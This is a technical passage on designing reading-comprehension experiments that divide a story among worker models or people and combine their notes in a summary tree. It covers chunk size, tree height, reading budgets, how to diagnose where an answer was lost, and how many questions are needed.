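A worker who knows about a poisoning may see evidence of it everywhere, for example whenever Paul pours tea. To check for this, the experimenter could give other workers a false ending, in which the uncle dies after a fall on the stairs. If those workers find just as many suspicious details around the staircase, reports from the second pass deserve little trust.

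A more basic objection is that somebody has to suspect what the workers should look for, so the second pass would help least with stories that hide the most. In Anna's story, poison is easy to suspect because the doctor mentions it. If the doctor had said nothing, the account of the ending would include only a drink that Anna left, and the worker with chunk 2 would have little more reason to report the bottle than before.

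One reply is that workers can list unexplained details during the first pass without suspecting anything. A boot that vanishes from a hotel room is odd even to someone who has never heard of the hound. Yun and colleagues kept only setups that the story did not fully explain when it introduced them, so a list of unexplained details might include many of those setups. It could also include Anna's behaviour, because nothing in chunk 5 explains why she leaves the room.

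The reply doesn't work for the bottle, because tidying is a good explanation for moving it, just as an invitation explains why the killer is at dinner. A clue with an innocent explanation won't be on the list, so the experimenter needs another way to catch it, such as the column for objects that move or a second reading with a good account of the ending.

The list also grows quickly. At three entries per chunk, it would have 30 entries for Anna's story and 600 for a novel of 200 chunks, and most of them would never matter. Even with a prose list that contained only real setups, GPT-4.1-mini missed about four payoffs in ten, and a list full of false leads would probably be harder to use.

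### One worker per character

Another option is to divide the story by character, so that one worker reads every passage about Anna. This worker sees her short answer, her exit from the room and the untouched glass in order, and can describe how her behaviour changes. This directly addresses task loss for character arcs.

*ArcANE* (2026) gives some reason to think that such a description is useful. It tests whether models playing a character behave as that character would at a particular point in a novel, using 87 characters from 19 novels. All six models did best with a written account of the character's development up to the chapter in question, scoring 2.2 to 8.4 points higher than with the next-best kind of context. But the models were playing roles rather than answering questions about a plot. They also received the accounts ready-made, so the result does not show whether a worker who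 reads only one character's passages could write a good one.

Somebody also has to sort the passages first, which means reading the whole story and recognising every alias. A character worker may then read much more than one chunk. Anna appears in at least seven of the ten chunks, so a worker given all of them in full would read at least 70% of the story. To keep the comparison with ordinary workers fair, the experimenter could give Anna's worker only the sentences around each appearance, up to 600 tokens in total.

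No single worker covers a question about two characters, and storyline search was already weak on relations between characters. Assigning a worker to each pair would fill that gap, but six characters would require fifteen workers.

Workers can still miss foreshadowing. Paul's worker reads that Paul moved the bottle, that the narrator praised him and that he brought Anna a drink. But if Paul is out of the room when the doctor speaks, his worker never learns about the poison and has no more reason to report the bottle than the worker with chunk 2 did.

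## Choosing chunk size, tree height and budget

Second readings, fuller records and workers assigned to characters all take extra reading. To compare such arrangements, an experimenter needs to know how much text the workers will read and how many times they will summarise a detail before it reaches the root worker. For a summary tree, the experimenter can calculate both with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of a summary tree

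Let T be the length of the story, c the length of a chunk, s the length of a note, and w the worker's window, meaning the most text one worker may read at once. All four are in tokens. Then

number of chunks n = T / c

fan-in b = w / s

height h = log n to base b

Round the number of chunks and the height up, and the fan-in down. The total amount of reading is about

T × (1 + (s/c) × b/(b − 1))

The 1 stands for the story, which the workers at height 0 read once. They write n notes with a total length of T × s/c, and the workers at height 1 read those notes. Each further height has about 1/b as many notes to read as the one below, and the sum 1 + 1/b + 1/b² + … never exceeds b/(b − 1).

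A detail passes through h notes before it reaches the root worker. If each summary keeps it with probability r, it arrives with probability rʰ. The results below are for Anna's 6,000-token story, with 600-token chunks, 100-token notes and an assumed r of 0.7.

| | 600-token window | 1,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | 6 | 10 |
| Height | 2 | 1 |
| Calls | 13 | 11 |
| Tokens read | 7,200 | 7,000 |
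| Chance that a detail reaches the root worker | 49% | 70% |

The second level of summaries adds less than 3% to the reading but lowers the detail's chance of reaching the root worker by 21 percentage points. The gap widens when an answer needs several details. If the root worker needs the bottle, the coldness and the poisoning, and each survives independently, all three arrive 34% of the time with the lower tree and 12% with the taller one.

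The same holds for a novel of 120,000 tokens in 200 chunks. The window has to be about s × n^(1/h) to keep the height at h.

| Height | Window needed | Tokens read | Chance that a detail arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 140,000 | 70% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 141,400 | 49% |
| 3 | 600 | 144,000 | 34% |

Most of the reading happens at the bottom of the tree, so adding levels increases the total reading only a little, but it loses a lot of detail. The experimenter should therefore use as few levels as the context window allows, unless the root worker can't handle that many notes at once.

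### Errors that grow with height

The formula assumes every summary is equally likely to keep a detail. An early test by EleutherAI, an AI research group, suggests that this likelihood can fall as a task gets deeper. The group gave GPT-3 arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, which must be solved from the inside out. When the model wrote down each step, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it gave only the answer, it got 15%, 4% and 2%.

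Working in steps helped at every depth. But if each level had the same 66% chance of success, accuracy would have been 44% with two levels and 29% with three. The share of wrong steps rose from 34% to 80%, so individual steps also got harder for the model. With three levels, nearly half the responses were malformed, mostly because of unbalanced brackets.

GPT-3 wrote all the steps in one response, so the steps were not split among isolated workers. A second version used separate queries, for functions that each depended on several values of a simpler function, and accuracy fell from 22% to 6% to 1%. Errors matter more in arithmetic than in reading, though, because one wrong step ruins the result, while a root worker can do without one note if another contains the same fact.

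There is some evidence from novels too. Wu and colleagues' raters scored whole-book summaries well below the summaries from any single stage of the tree. They judged each stage only against the text its worker received, so mistakes from earlier stages did not count against it, while the whole-book ratings included mistakes from every stage.

### Longer notes and smaller chunks

With a 600-token window, changing the length of the notes or chunks in Anna's story has these effects:

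| Chunk | Note | Fan-in | Height | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 6,500 |
| 600 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 7,200 |
| 600 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 9,200 |
| 300 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 25 | 8,400 |
| 150 | 100 | 6 | 3 | 50 | 10,900 |

A longer note has room for more details, but fewer notes fit in the next worker's window, so the tree gets taller. If 100-token notes need two levels and keep a detail 70% of the time at each level, the detail reaches the top 49% of the time. To match that, 200-token notes that need three levels have to keep it 79% of the time at each level, and 50-token notes that need only one level have to keep it 49% of the time. The experimenter can estimate these rates by planting a few details in a practice story and counting how many appear in notes of each length.

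Smaller chunks make more work for everyone above height 0. They let each worker describe its text more fully, since a 100-token note is a third the length of a 300-token chunk but only a sixth the length of a 600-token one. However, the extra facts then have to fit into the next summary, which has the same limit as before.

The choice is simpler if the tree has a height of 1 and the root worker can read a fixed number of tokens. If the notes total 1,000 tokens, ten workers can write 100 each, or five can write 200 each about chunks of 1,200 tokens. Either way the notes are a sixth as long as the story, so chunk size changes only which passages the same worker reads. With five chunks, one worker reads both the doctor's news and the scene with the drink, and can report that Anna may be afraid of poison. But chunks 2 to 9 of the ten cover 4,800 tokens, so a chunk containing both the bottle and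 the doctor's news would have to cover most of the story.

### One question or many

*QuALITY* has about 18 questions per text, so the budget depends heavily on whether workers must reread the story for each one. The table compares four arrangements for Anna's story. Both trees have a height of 1, and the search uses four subquestions per question and the index of ten short entries.

| Arrangement | Tokens read once | Tokens read per question | Total for 18 questions |
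|---|---|---|---|
| Question-blind tree | 6,000 | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Index and search | 6,000 | 2,600 | 52,800 |
| Whole-text reader | 0 | 6,000 | 108,000 |
| Question-aware tree | 0 | 7,000 | 126,000 |

The search figures include the root worker's notes only once, although a model would read them again at every step. Even so, from the second question onwards, building an index takes less reading than rerunning the tree. The question-blind tree takes the least reading, but its notes are less likely to contain the answer, as Wu and colleagues found. Search falls in between because workers reread only some of the chunks.

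A question-aware tree also requires more reading than giving one reader the whole story. The extra reading can be worth it on very long inputs, because a single reader may start to make more mistakes.

### When splitting beats a single reader

Xu and colleagues worked out conditions under which a group with small chunks should beat one stronger model that reads everything. They treat the group's score, as a share of the ideal score, as a product of three fractions:

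overall fidelity = task fidelity × aggregation fidelity × local fidelity

Task fidelity is the score the best possible root worker could get from the best possible notes, divided by the score of a correct answer. Aggregation fidelity is the actual root worker's score divided by the best possible root worker's score when both have those notes. Local fidelity is the actual root worker's score on the real notes divided by its score on the best possible notes. If the three are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their product is about 0.65, so the group gets about 65% of the score of a correct answer. Each fidelity falls as the loss of the same name grows.

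The instructions affect task fidelity because even ideal notes must keep to a fixed format and length. For example, when the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, the answer can get lost if each worker reports only the second-smallest number in its chunk, but it always reaches the root worker if each reports its two smallest. No instruction that short is sure to get the mention of Paul's bottle to the root worker.

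In the argument for splitting, the loss at each stage is the negative logarithm of its fidelity, so the three losses add up. Xu and colleagues assume that a single reader's loss grows faster than the length of the text, and that each chunk adds no more than a fixed amount to the group's loss, including the loss from combining notes. Under these assumptions, the group's loss grows at most in proportion to length, so beyond some length the single reader must do worse.

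The first assumption fits some of their tests. When Llama-70B had to look up one value in a long list of pairs, it was always right up to 32,000 tokens, but right 91% of the time at 64,000 and 15% at 128,000. But GPT-4o was still always right at 128,000. The loss also can't keep growing when questions have four options, because a reader who guesses still gets about a quarter of them right.

The second assumption is doubtful for stories, since the last chapter of a mystery can make details in every earlier chapter matter. The result also only compares the two methods, so both may do badly. If each chunk reduces the remaining score by 1%, a group with 200 chunks keeps only 13% of the original score, and could still do better than a single reader.

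A short story is probably too short for splitting to help in this way. GPT-4o did as well with 8,000 tokens as with 1,000 on the lookup task and on another task, finding a number by its rank. If a capable model can already read 6,000 tokens without getting confused, dividing them among workers removes little confusion and can still hide clues.

### Chunk sizes on long inputs

Xu and colleagues also varied the chunk size on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The table shows Llama-70B's results on the two tasks from the overlap test, answering questions about long texts and naming a masked speaker. The first column of scores gives word overlap with the reference answers, and the second gives accuracy.

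| Chunk size in tokens | Questions about texts | Naming the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 16,000 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 32,000 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 64,000 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Whole input | 0.56 | 0.18 |

On questions about texts, the model did better with chunks of 16,000 tokens than with the whole input, but worse with two chunks of 64,000. If small chunks hide evidence and large ones confuse the model, that would explain the first result but not the second. On naming the speaker, where the clues can be scattered, larger chunks kept helping. Splitting never beat reading the whole text on this task, and the model usually failed even with the whole text.

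The best chunk size also depended on the model. On the same questions about texts, GPT-4o-mini did best with chunks of 32,000 tokens, while Qwen2.5-72B did equally well with 8,000 and 16,000. The steady rise in naming the speaker was clear only for Llama.

Testing every chunk size on every document takes a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues tested each size on a few random documents and used the one with the best average for the whole set. On questions about texts, five documents per size were enough to match the best score for all three models, but three were too few for any of them. On summaries, Llama needed ten, and GPT-4o-mini was still 0.01 below its best score with ten.

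A small sample can work because several sizes often score about equally well, so choosing a size close to the best one lowers the score only slightly. But Xu and colleagues used the shortcut only on tasks where a reader's confusion was the main problem. If the main problem is scattered evidence, as it is with Anna's drink, the largest chunk allowed may score best in the test. The experimenter should also choose the size on different stories from those used for the final result, because a lucky choice would otherwise inflate the score.

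These models all date from 2024, and current ones can handle much longer inputs. The best sizes in these tests are therefore a poor guide for a new experiment, but the shortcut is still useful.

### Workers with 8,000 tokens each

In a more recent test, Sandlund compared GPT-5.4, which read the whole document, with the small model trained to delegate to its own copies. Each copy could use at most 8,000 tokens. One benchmark, OOLONG-synth, joins many short items into a long document and asks questions that require classifying and counting them. The table also gives the small model's results on two tasks from another benchmark, RULER, which are to follow a variable through a series of assignments and to find the most common words.

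| Document length in tokens | OOLONG-synth, small model | OOLONG-synth, GPT-5.4 | Variable tracking, small model | Common words, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.606 | 0.718 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40,000 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 80,000 | 0.561 | 0.539 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 160,000 | 0.464 | 0.556 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 320,000 | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

At 320,000 tokens the model was almost level with GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth, which is impressive for a much smaller model whose copies each saw so little of the input. Sandlund's claim that it matches GPT-5.4 beyond 40,000 tokens is less certain, because it trailed by nine points at 160,000. With only 30 questions at each length, even a gap that large could be chance.

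Sandlund trained the model to use a running note for tasks like variable tracking, where order matters, so a longer document means more updates to the note. If the model retains 92% of its accuracy over every 80,000 tokens, it should retain 85% over 160,000 and 72% over 320,000. It actually retained 84% and 64%. These results are consistent with errors building up with each update, plus some further decline, but each figure comes from only five questions. The training documents were also no longer than 14,000 tokens, so the model may have handled longer ones poorly.

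The common-words task failed because a word can be common in the whole document without standing out in any one part, so a worker that reports only its most frequent words may leave it out. In a story, a worker may leave out Anna's coldness for the same reason. By contrast, the small model always found a single planted fact, even at 320,000 tokens.

None of these tasks is a story, and the results say little about untrained models, which mostly delegated badly.

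### Trees with more than one level

In recursive language models, where the root model uses code to call other models, the experimenter can limit the number of levels of calls. With a limit of 0, the root model works alone. With a limit of 1, it can call other models, which corresponds to a tree of height 1. With a limit of 2, those models can also write code and call others. Zhang and colleagues tested limits up to 3, with GPT-5 at the root and GPT-5-mini below it. The scores are out of 100.

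| Limit | Questions about code | Search through 1,000 documents | Classifying and counting items | Comparing pairs of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first three tasks, most of the benefit came from the first level or two. Only the pair-comparison task kept clearly improving with more levels, and it had just 20 questions. That task requires checking nearly every pair of items, so there is much more work to delegate. A question about connected clues is a little like this. An experimenter could give each pair of Anna's chunks to a worker, and one worker would see both the bottle and the doctor's news. But ten chunks make 45 pairs, so the workers would read 54,000 tokens, nine times the length of the story, and each would see two chunks instead of one.

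In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) found that a second level of recursion lowered scores. On classifying and counting, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1 to 33.7 and Kimi K2 from 60.0 to 55.0. Each drop amounts to less than two of the 20 questions, and the test was run only once. Some errors came from the format of the answers. Kimi sometimes returned program code instead of an answer, and DeepSeek scored 0 without any recursion because the marking rejected its long explanations.

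The drawbacks of extra levels are clearer. On a simple search for a planted number, DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds when it read the text directly, 89 seconds with one level and 345 with two. In one two-level run, it listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics from its training data instead of using the text.

Those models had no special training in delegation. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for solving its own task and, on some tasks, also for giving its copies work that they completed successfully. One of their tests used long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, which are closer to stories than the other material here. The model could use two levels below the root, but nearly all successful runs used only one. The model scored 0.320, compared with 0.203 for a model trained to work alone.

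The advantage probably comes mostly from reading more of the transcript. The model that worked alone had too little room during training to take in a whole transcript, so it learned to search for words and patterns instead. Delegating also took about 14 times as long. In a crafting game, where making one item can require making several others first, the trained model used much deeper trees. Their levels follow the structure of the problem, whereas the transcripts only had to be cut up once. On the hardest crafting problems, the trained model succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 20% for the model working alone.

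Recursion also isn't the only way to handle a long document. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives earlier GPT-5 results on OOLONG-synth, with documents of up to four million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59% when it read everything directly, 64% as a recursive language model, and 72% as a coding agent.

There is also a theoretical result in favour of depth. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that systems with a fixed number of levels can solve no more kinds of problem than one model that keeps summarising its own work, while systems with unlimited depth can solve more. But the proof assumes that every call can hold at least the whole input, so it concerns how much computation a system can do, whereas the workers in a reading experiment are limited in what they can see.

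### Hours of human work

When the workers are people, time matters more than tokens. Wu and colleagues' workers usually took 10 to 15 minutes on one piece of the divided summarising task, compared with over 13 hours for a whole book. Dividing the task makes it possible to use people who could never spend two days on one answer, but it doesn't reduce the total work. At that rate, the 224 or so notes in a tree with 200 chunks would take 37 to 56 hours. Wu and colleagues avoided this by having models write most of the notes and having people work on only a sample.

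They estimated that a 600-token chunk alone would take 2.5 minutes to read and 4 minutes of writing. At that speed, ten people would need 65 minutes in total to read Anna's story and write notes on it, and the root worker would need about 4 more to read the notes. One person could read the whole story in 25 minutes, but if the ten work at the same time, the root worker can start after 6.5 minutes.

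Writing takes people longer than reading, so a taller tree adds more work than the token count suggests. If combining notes takes as long as summarising a chunk, the two extra workers in the tree of height 2 add 13 minutes of work, while the root worker saves about 3 minutes by reading fewer notes. Total working time rises by about 14%, although the number of tokens read rises by less than 3%. The root worker also waits another 6.5 minutes, or longer if one person is slow.

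## Finding where the answer was lost

If a group gets half of its questions wrong, the experimenter can't tell from the score alone whether to improve the workers' instructions, find a better root worker or stop splitting the story. The experimenter can find out by running the same questions again and changing only one thing in each run. Xu and colleagues supply the three ratios to calculate, but they did not measure them directly. They varied the chunk size and measured how much the results differed from a single reader's. No published experiment appears to have measured all three ratios on stories.

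### Five conditions

The scores in this example are invented, and every question has four options.

| Condition | Who answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No story, only the question and options | Actual root worker | 25% |
| The whole story | Whole-text reader | 90% |
| Ideal notes | Best root worker available | 81% |
| Ideal notes | Actual root worker | 72% |
| Actual notes | Actual root worker | 54% |

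Dividing each of the last three scores by the one above it gives the share of the score that remains after each change. Replacing the story with ideal notes keeps 81/90, or 0.90, which measures task loss. Replacing the best root worker with the actual one keeps 72/81, or 0.89, which measures aggregation loss. Replacing the ideal notes with the workers' own keeps 54/72, or 0.75, which measures local loss. This last change loses the largest share, so the experimenter should try to improve the workers' notes first.

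The best root worker available may not be the best possible. If a stronger one later scores 85% with the same ideal notes, part of what looked like task loss was aggregation loss.

The whole-text reader is likewise only a substitute for a perfect answer. Measured against 100%, the ideal notes keep 0.81 of the score instead of 0.90. A long text can also confuse the reader, so its score is not an upper limit and the first ratio can exceed 1. On questions about long texts, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.23 for word overlap when it read everything and 0.42 when Xu and colleagues split the text into chunks of 32,000 tokens.

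For short stories, human accuracy is still the best reference point. Pang and colleagues report 93.5% on 367 questions about 20 texts, and 89.1% on the hard subset. Both figures are for the majority vote of three people, so a single reader may do worse.

For novels, recent model scores are much lower. The larger Qwen3 model that Ou and Lapata tested answered between 34% and 60% of the questions correctly by direct reading, depending on the question set. Storyline search with the same model did better on every set, scoring 40.3% on DetectiveQA, 60.3% on NovelQA and 69.2% on LiteraryQA, so the model's direct reading can't be treated as a perfect answer. Newer models may do much better, so an experimenter should test a current model on the chosen stories instead of relying on a published score.

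### Writing ideal notes

Xu and colleagues define ideal notes as the best possible notes within a fixed format, which leaves open whether their writer may know the rest of the story. A writer who knows how Anna's story ends will mention the medicine bottle in chunk 2. This raises the score with ideal notes, so the actual worker's omission of the bottle counts as the worker's error, even though the bottle looked trivial. For such omissions to count as task loss, the ideal notes must be the best that a careful worker could write from the same input.

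One way to produce them is as follows:

1. Two skilled people who don't know the story each write a note on the chunk, with the actual workers' instructions and length limit but no time limit. They see the question only if the actual workers did.
2. A third person, who has also read only that chunk, combines the two notes within the same limit.
3. Someone with the whole story corrects misreadings but adds nothing.

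Ten chunks would need thirty writers, so separate calls to a strong model may have to do most of the writing. In a taller tree, the experimenter needs ideal notes at every level below the root. The last ratio then includes mistakes by workers who combine notes as well as by those who read chunks.

The person making the corrections can easily give away the answer. "Paul moves a medicine bottle" is a fact from chunk 2, but "Paul moves the bottle nervously" is a hint if the chunk doesn't mention nerves. Even choosing among true sentences can be a hint. Pang and colleagues gave models up to 300 words of each text, selecting the sentences that best matched the correct answer. The best score was 78.3%. When they matched sentences to the question instead, the best score was 55.4%, though on a different set of questions. The higher score may be due to better evidence, but the models may also have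 picked the option that most resembled the excerpt.

To check for this, the experimenter can give a root worker one ideal note at a time, along with a question that needs several chunks. If the worker often answers correctly from a single note, that note probably contains information that its chunk doesn't.

### Guessing and prior knowledge

Someone who knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction is

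corrected score = (score − g) / (1 − g)

where g is the score from guessing. With g at 25%, the whole-text reader's 90% becomes 86.7% and the group's 54% becomes 38.7%. The group therefore keeps 45% of the above-chance score, not the 60% that the raw figures suggest. The three ratios become 0.86, 0.84 and 0.62, so the workers' notes look worse than before. If the group either knows an answer or guesses blindly, about 15 of its 54 correct answers per 100 questions are luck.

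But guesses usually draw on clues in the question and options. One model that Pang and colleagues trained on such questions scored 43.3% without seeing the story. If the no-story run scores above 25%, the experimenter should use that score as g. With g at 40%, for example, the group would keep only 28% of the above-baseline score.

A root worker may also answer from memory of the story instead of from the notes. GPT-3 did so well on NarrativeQA without any notes that a high score would have shown almost nothing about the notes if Wu and colleagues had relied on it as the root worker.

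Wu and colleagues used a different model, UnifiedQA, for their main test. Larger versions did better when given summaries, but not when the summaries were empty, which suggests that the gains came from reading the summaries. They treated the empty summaries as a lower bound and the Wikipedia plot summaries as an upper bound. The upper bound is generous because the NarrativeQA questions were based on those plot summaries.

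Every model that answers questions needs its own no-story run, including the whole-text reader and the best root worker. A stronger model may have memorized more stories, which could fill gaps in the ideal notes and hide task loss. The experimenter can also ask each question five times without the story, shuffling the options, and set aside those that the model gets right at least four times. Blind guessing would meet that threshold on fewer than 2% of questions. The experimenter should report scores with and without the removed questions.

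### Leaked context

Workers can also learn about the story during the experiment. When Wu and colleagues collected summaries of the opening chunks of each book, the same person usually summarised neighbouring chunks in a row. This saved time because that person already knew what had happened, but it also let people see more of the book than a model doing the same task. Wu and colleagues didn't expect this to affect their conclusions, though they later listed the arrangement among their mistakes. It would be a more serious problem in a reading experiment, because the result depends on limiting what each worker knows.

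With people, these rules prevent most leaks:

- Each person has only one role in a story, whether reading a chunk, combining notes or answering.
- Nobody answers the same question under two conditions.
- Workers report whether they recognise the story, and the experimenter replaces those who do.

Eleven people can still cover eleven stories if they change roles each time, with ten reading one chunk each and the other answering the questions. But each further condition needs new people to answer.

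When the workers are models, every call should start a new conversation, with stored memory, web search and shared files turned off. The experimenter should save the complete input of each call and have a script check that it contains only the permitted text. The root worker should get one question per call, because questions reveal parts of the plot. For example, "Who poisoned the uncle?" would help a root worker trying to explain Anna's untouched drink.

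To check whether workers see text outside their own chunks, the experimenter could add a detail to chunk 4, such as a clock that stopped at 4:17. If the worker with chunk 5 mentions the clock, it has seen text it shouldn't have. The experimenter can also ask workers about a neighbouring chunk after they hand in their notes. If they do better than workers who have read none of the story, they may have learned something from outside their chunk, but their own chunk may also have helped them guess.

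### What local approval proves

Judging the notes one by one, instead of running all these conditions, can miss where the answer was lost. A judge who compares each note only with its direct input, as the raters for Wu and colleagues did, can approve every step of a tree that ends in a poor summary. If the worker with chunk 9 reports a natural death, a worker at height 1 who repeats this has summarised the input correctly, so the judge should approve the note.

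Accumulated errors of this kind may not be the only reason whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any single step. Their raters had read the books, so they could notice omissions that someone judging a single step would miss. The ratings don't separate these two causes.

Local judges may even prefer the less useful note. The rating guidelines penalised small details that seemed unnecessary, and a medicine bottle in a sickroom would probably seem unnecessary. Raters also agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so local approval is less reliable when the earlier notes are poor.

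Wu and colleagues describe an alternative in which raters judge each note against all the original text it covers. Raters would use the lower notes as an aid and consult the original when those notes were contradictory or confusing. The rating at the top would then measure how well the summary represented the book. Wu and colleagues did not try this, partly because it would have made the raters' work harder.

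Reading the original chunks also takes longer than reading the notes. At the speed Wu and colleagues measured, a judge needs about 2 minutes to read five notes of 100 tokens, but 12.5 minutes to read the five chunks behind them. At the top of a tree with 200 chunks, the judge would have to read all 200, which takes more than eight hours. A judge who opens the original only when something looks wrong saves time, but has no reason to open chunk 2, because "Paul tidies the sickroom" looks fine.

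Judges can read everything when the stories are short, at least for a sample of notes. When the original is too long for anyone to read, this method brings back the problem that splitting was meant to solve.

### How many questions to ask

To tell 60% from 70%, an experiment needs about 350 questions per condition. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number per condition is about

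n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. In the example, the fall from 72% to 54% needs about 110 questions per condition, the fall from 90% to 81% about 240, and the fall from 81% to 72% about 345.

Showing which loss is largest takes more data. With 350 independent questions per condition, the 95% range is roughly 0.67 to 0.84 for the ratio of 0.75 and 0.82 to 0.97 for the ratio of 0.89, so the conclusion that the workers' notes lose the most would be borderline.

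Using the same questions in every condition makes differences between conditions easier to detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two sets of answers question by question, because a question that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 180 questions are enough to distinguish a score of 60% from one of 70%.

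Several questions about one story provide less information than the same number about different stories, since one badly written note can spoil many answers. Miller calculated the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average, for two sets of reading questions. Allowing for shared passages made the standard error about three times as large in one set and 1.1 times as large in the other. With a standard error three times as large, the experiment needs nine times as many questions for the same precision.

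With 18 questions per story, as in *QuALITY*, a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same story raises the number of questions needed by a factor of 1 + 17 × 0.1, or 2.7. The experiment would need about 945 questions from 53 stories, instead of one question from each of 350 stories. Adding stories is therefore more useful than adding questions about the same ones, though it means more notes to write.

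Having models answer each question several times reduces the noise from their varying answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The ten answers to each question must be averaged into one score, because they don't count as ten independent questions.

Reported margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. As a safeguard, its own method compares two samples from the same model. A reading experiment can do the same by running the actual notes and root worker twice. If identical runs often show a statistically significant difference, the margins are too narrow. *evalci* (2026) describes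 a Python library that handles paired and grouped questions.

### Tracing one wrong answer

The five conditions show which loss is largest on average, but not what went wrong with a particular question. For that, the experimenter has to read the notes:

1. List the facts that the answer depends on and the chunks they come from.
2. Look for each fact in the notes that the root worker read. If they are all there, the fault is aggregation loss.
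3. If a fact is missing or wrong, follow it down the tree to the last worker whose input still had it right.
4. Give that worker's input and instructions to several other careful workers. If most of them report the fact correctly, the original worker made a mistake, which is local loss. If most of them leave it out too, it is task loss.
5. Put the fact back into the note and rerun every step above it. If the answer becomes right, and stays right when repeated, the missing fact was probably the cause.

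Wu and colleagues report that they could often trace a wrong answer to its source in this way, most easily when it concerned an isolated fact. A wrong answer about Anna's coldness is harder to trace because the signs of it are spread over six chunks. Restoring one curt reply may change nothing, so the experimenter has to restore several signs together.

Suppose the root worker in the question-blind tree answers that Anna wasn't thirsty. Its notes mention the poisoning and the untouched drink, but not the bottle or her coldness. The worker with chunk 2 reported the bottle, but a worker at height 1 dropped it. When five other people combine the same notes, they all drop it too, so this is task loss. In the same test on chunks 3 to 8, most careful workers also leave out Anna's behaviour.

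The root worker may still be at fault. If the best root worker reads the same two notes and chooses "she fears that Paul has poisoned it", the notes were good enough for this question and the actual root worker combined them badly. The error then counts as aggregation loss, even though restoring the bottle might also have led to the right answer. An experimenter who stopped after finding that the bottle was missing would have wrongly blamed the split.

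With search by subquestion, a fact may be missing because no worker asked for it. To find out why, the experimenter can give the best root worker the same index and number of subquestions. If the best worker asks about the medicine, the actual root worker searched badly. If it doesn't, the index probably gave too little reason to ask.
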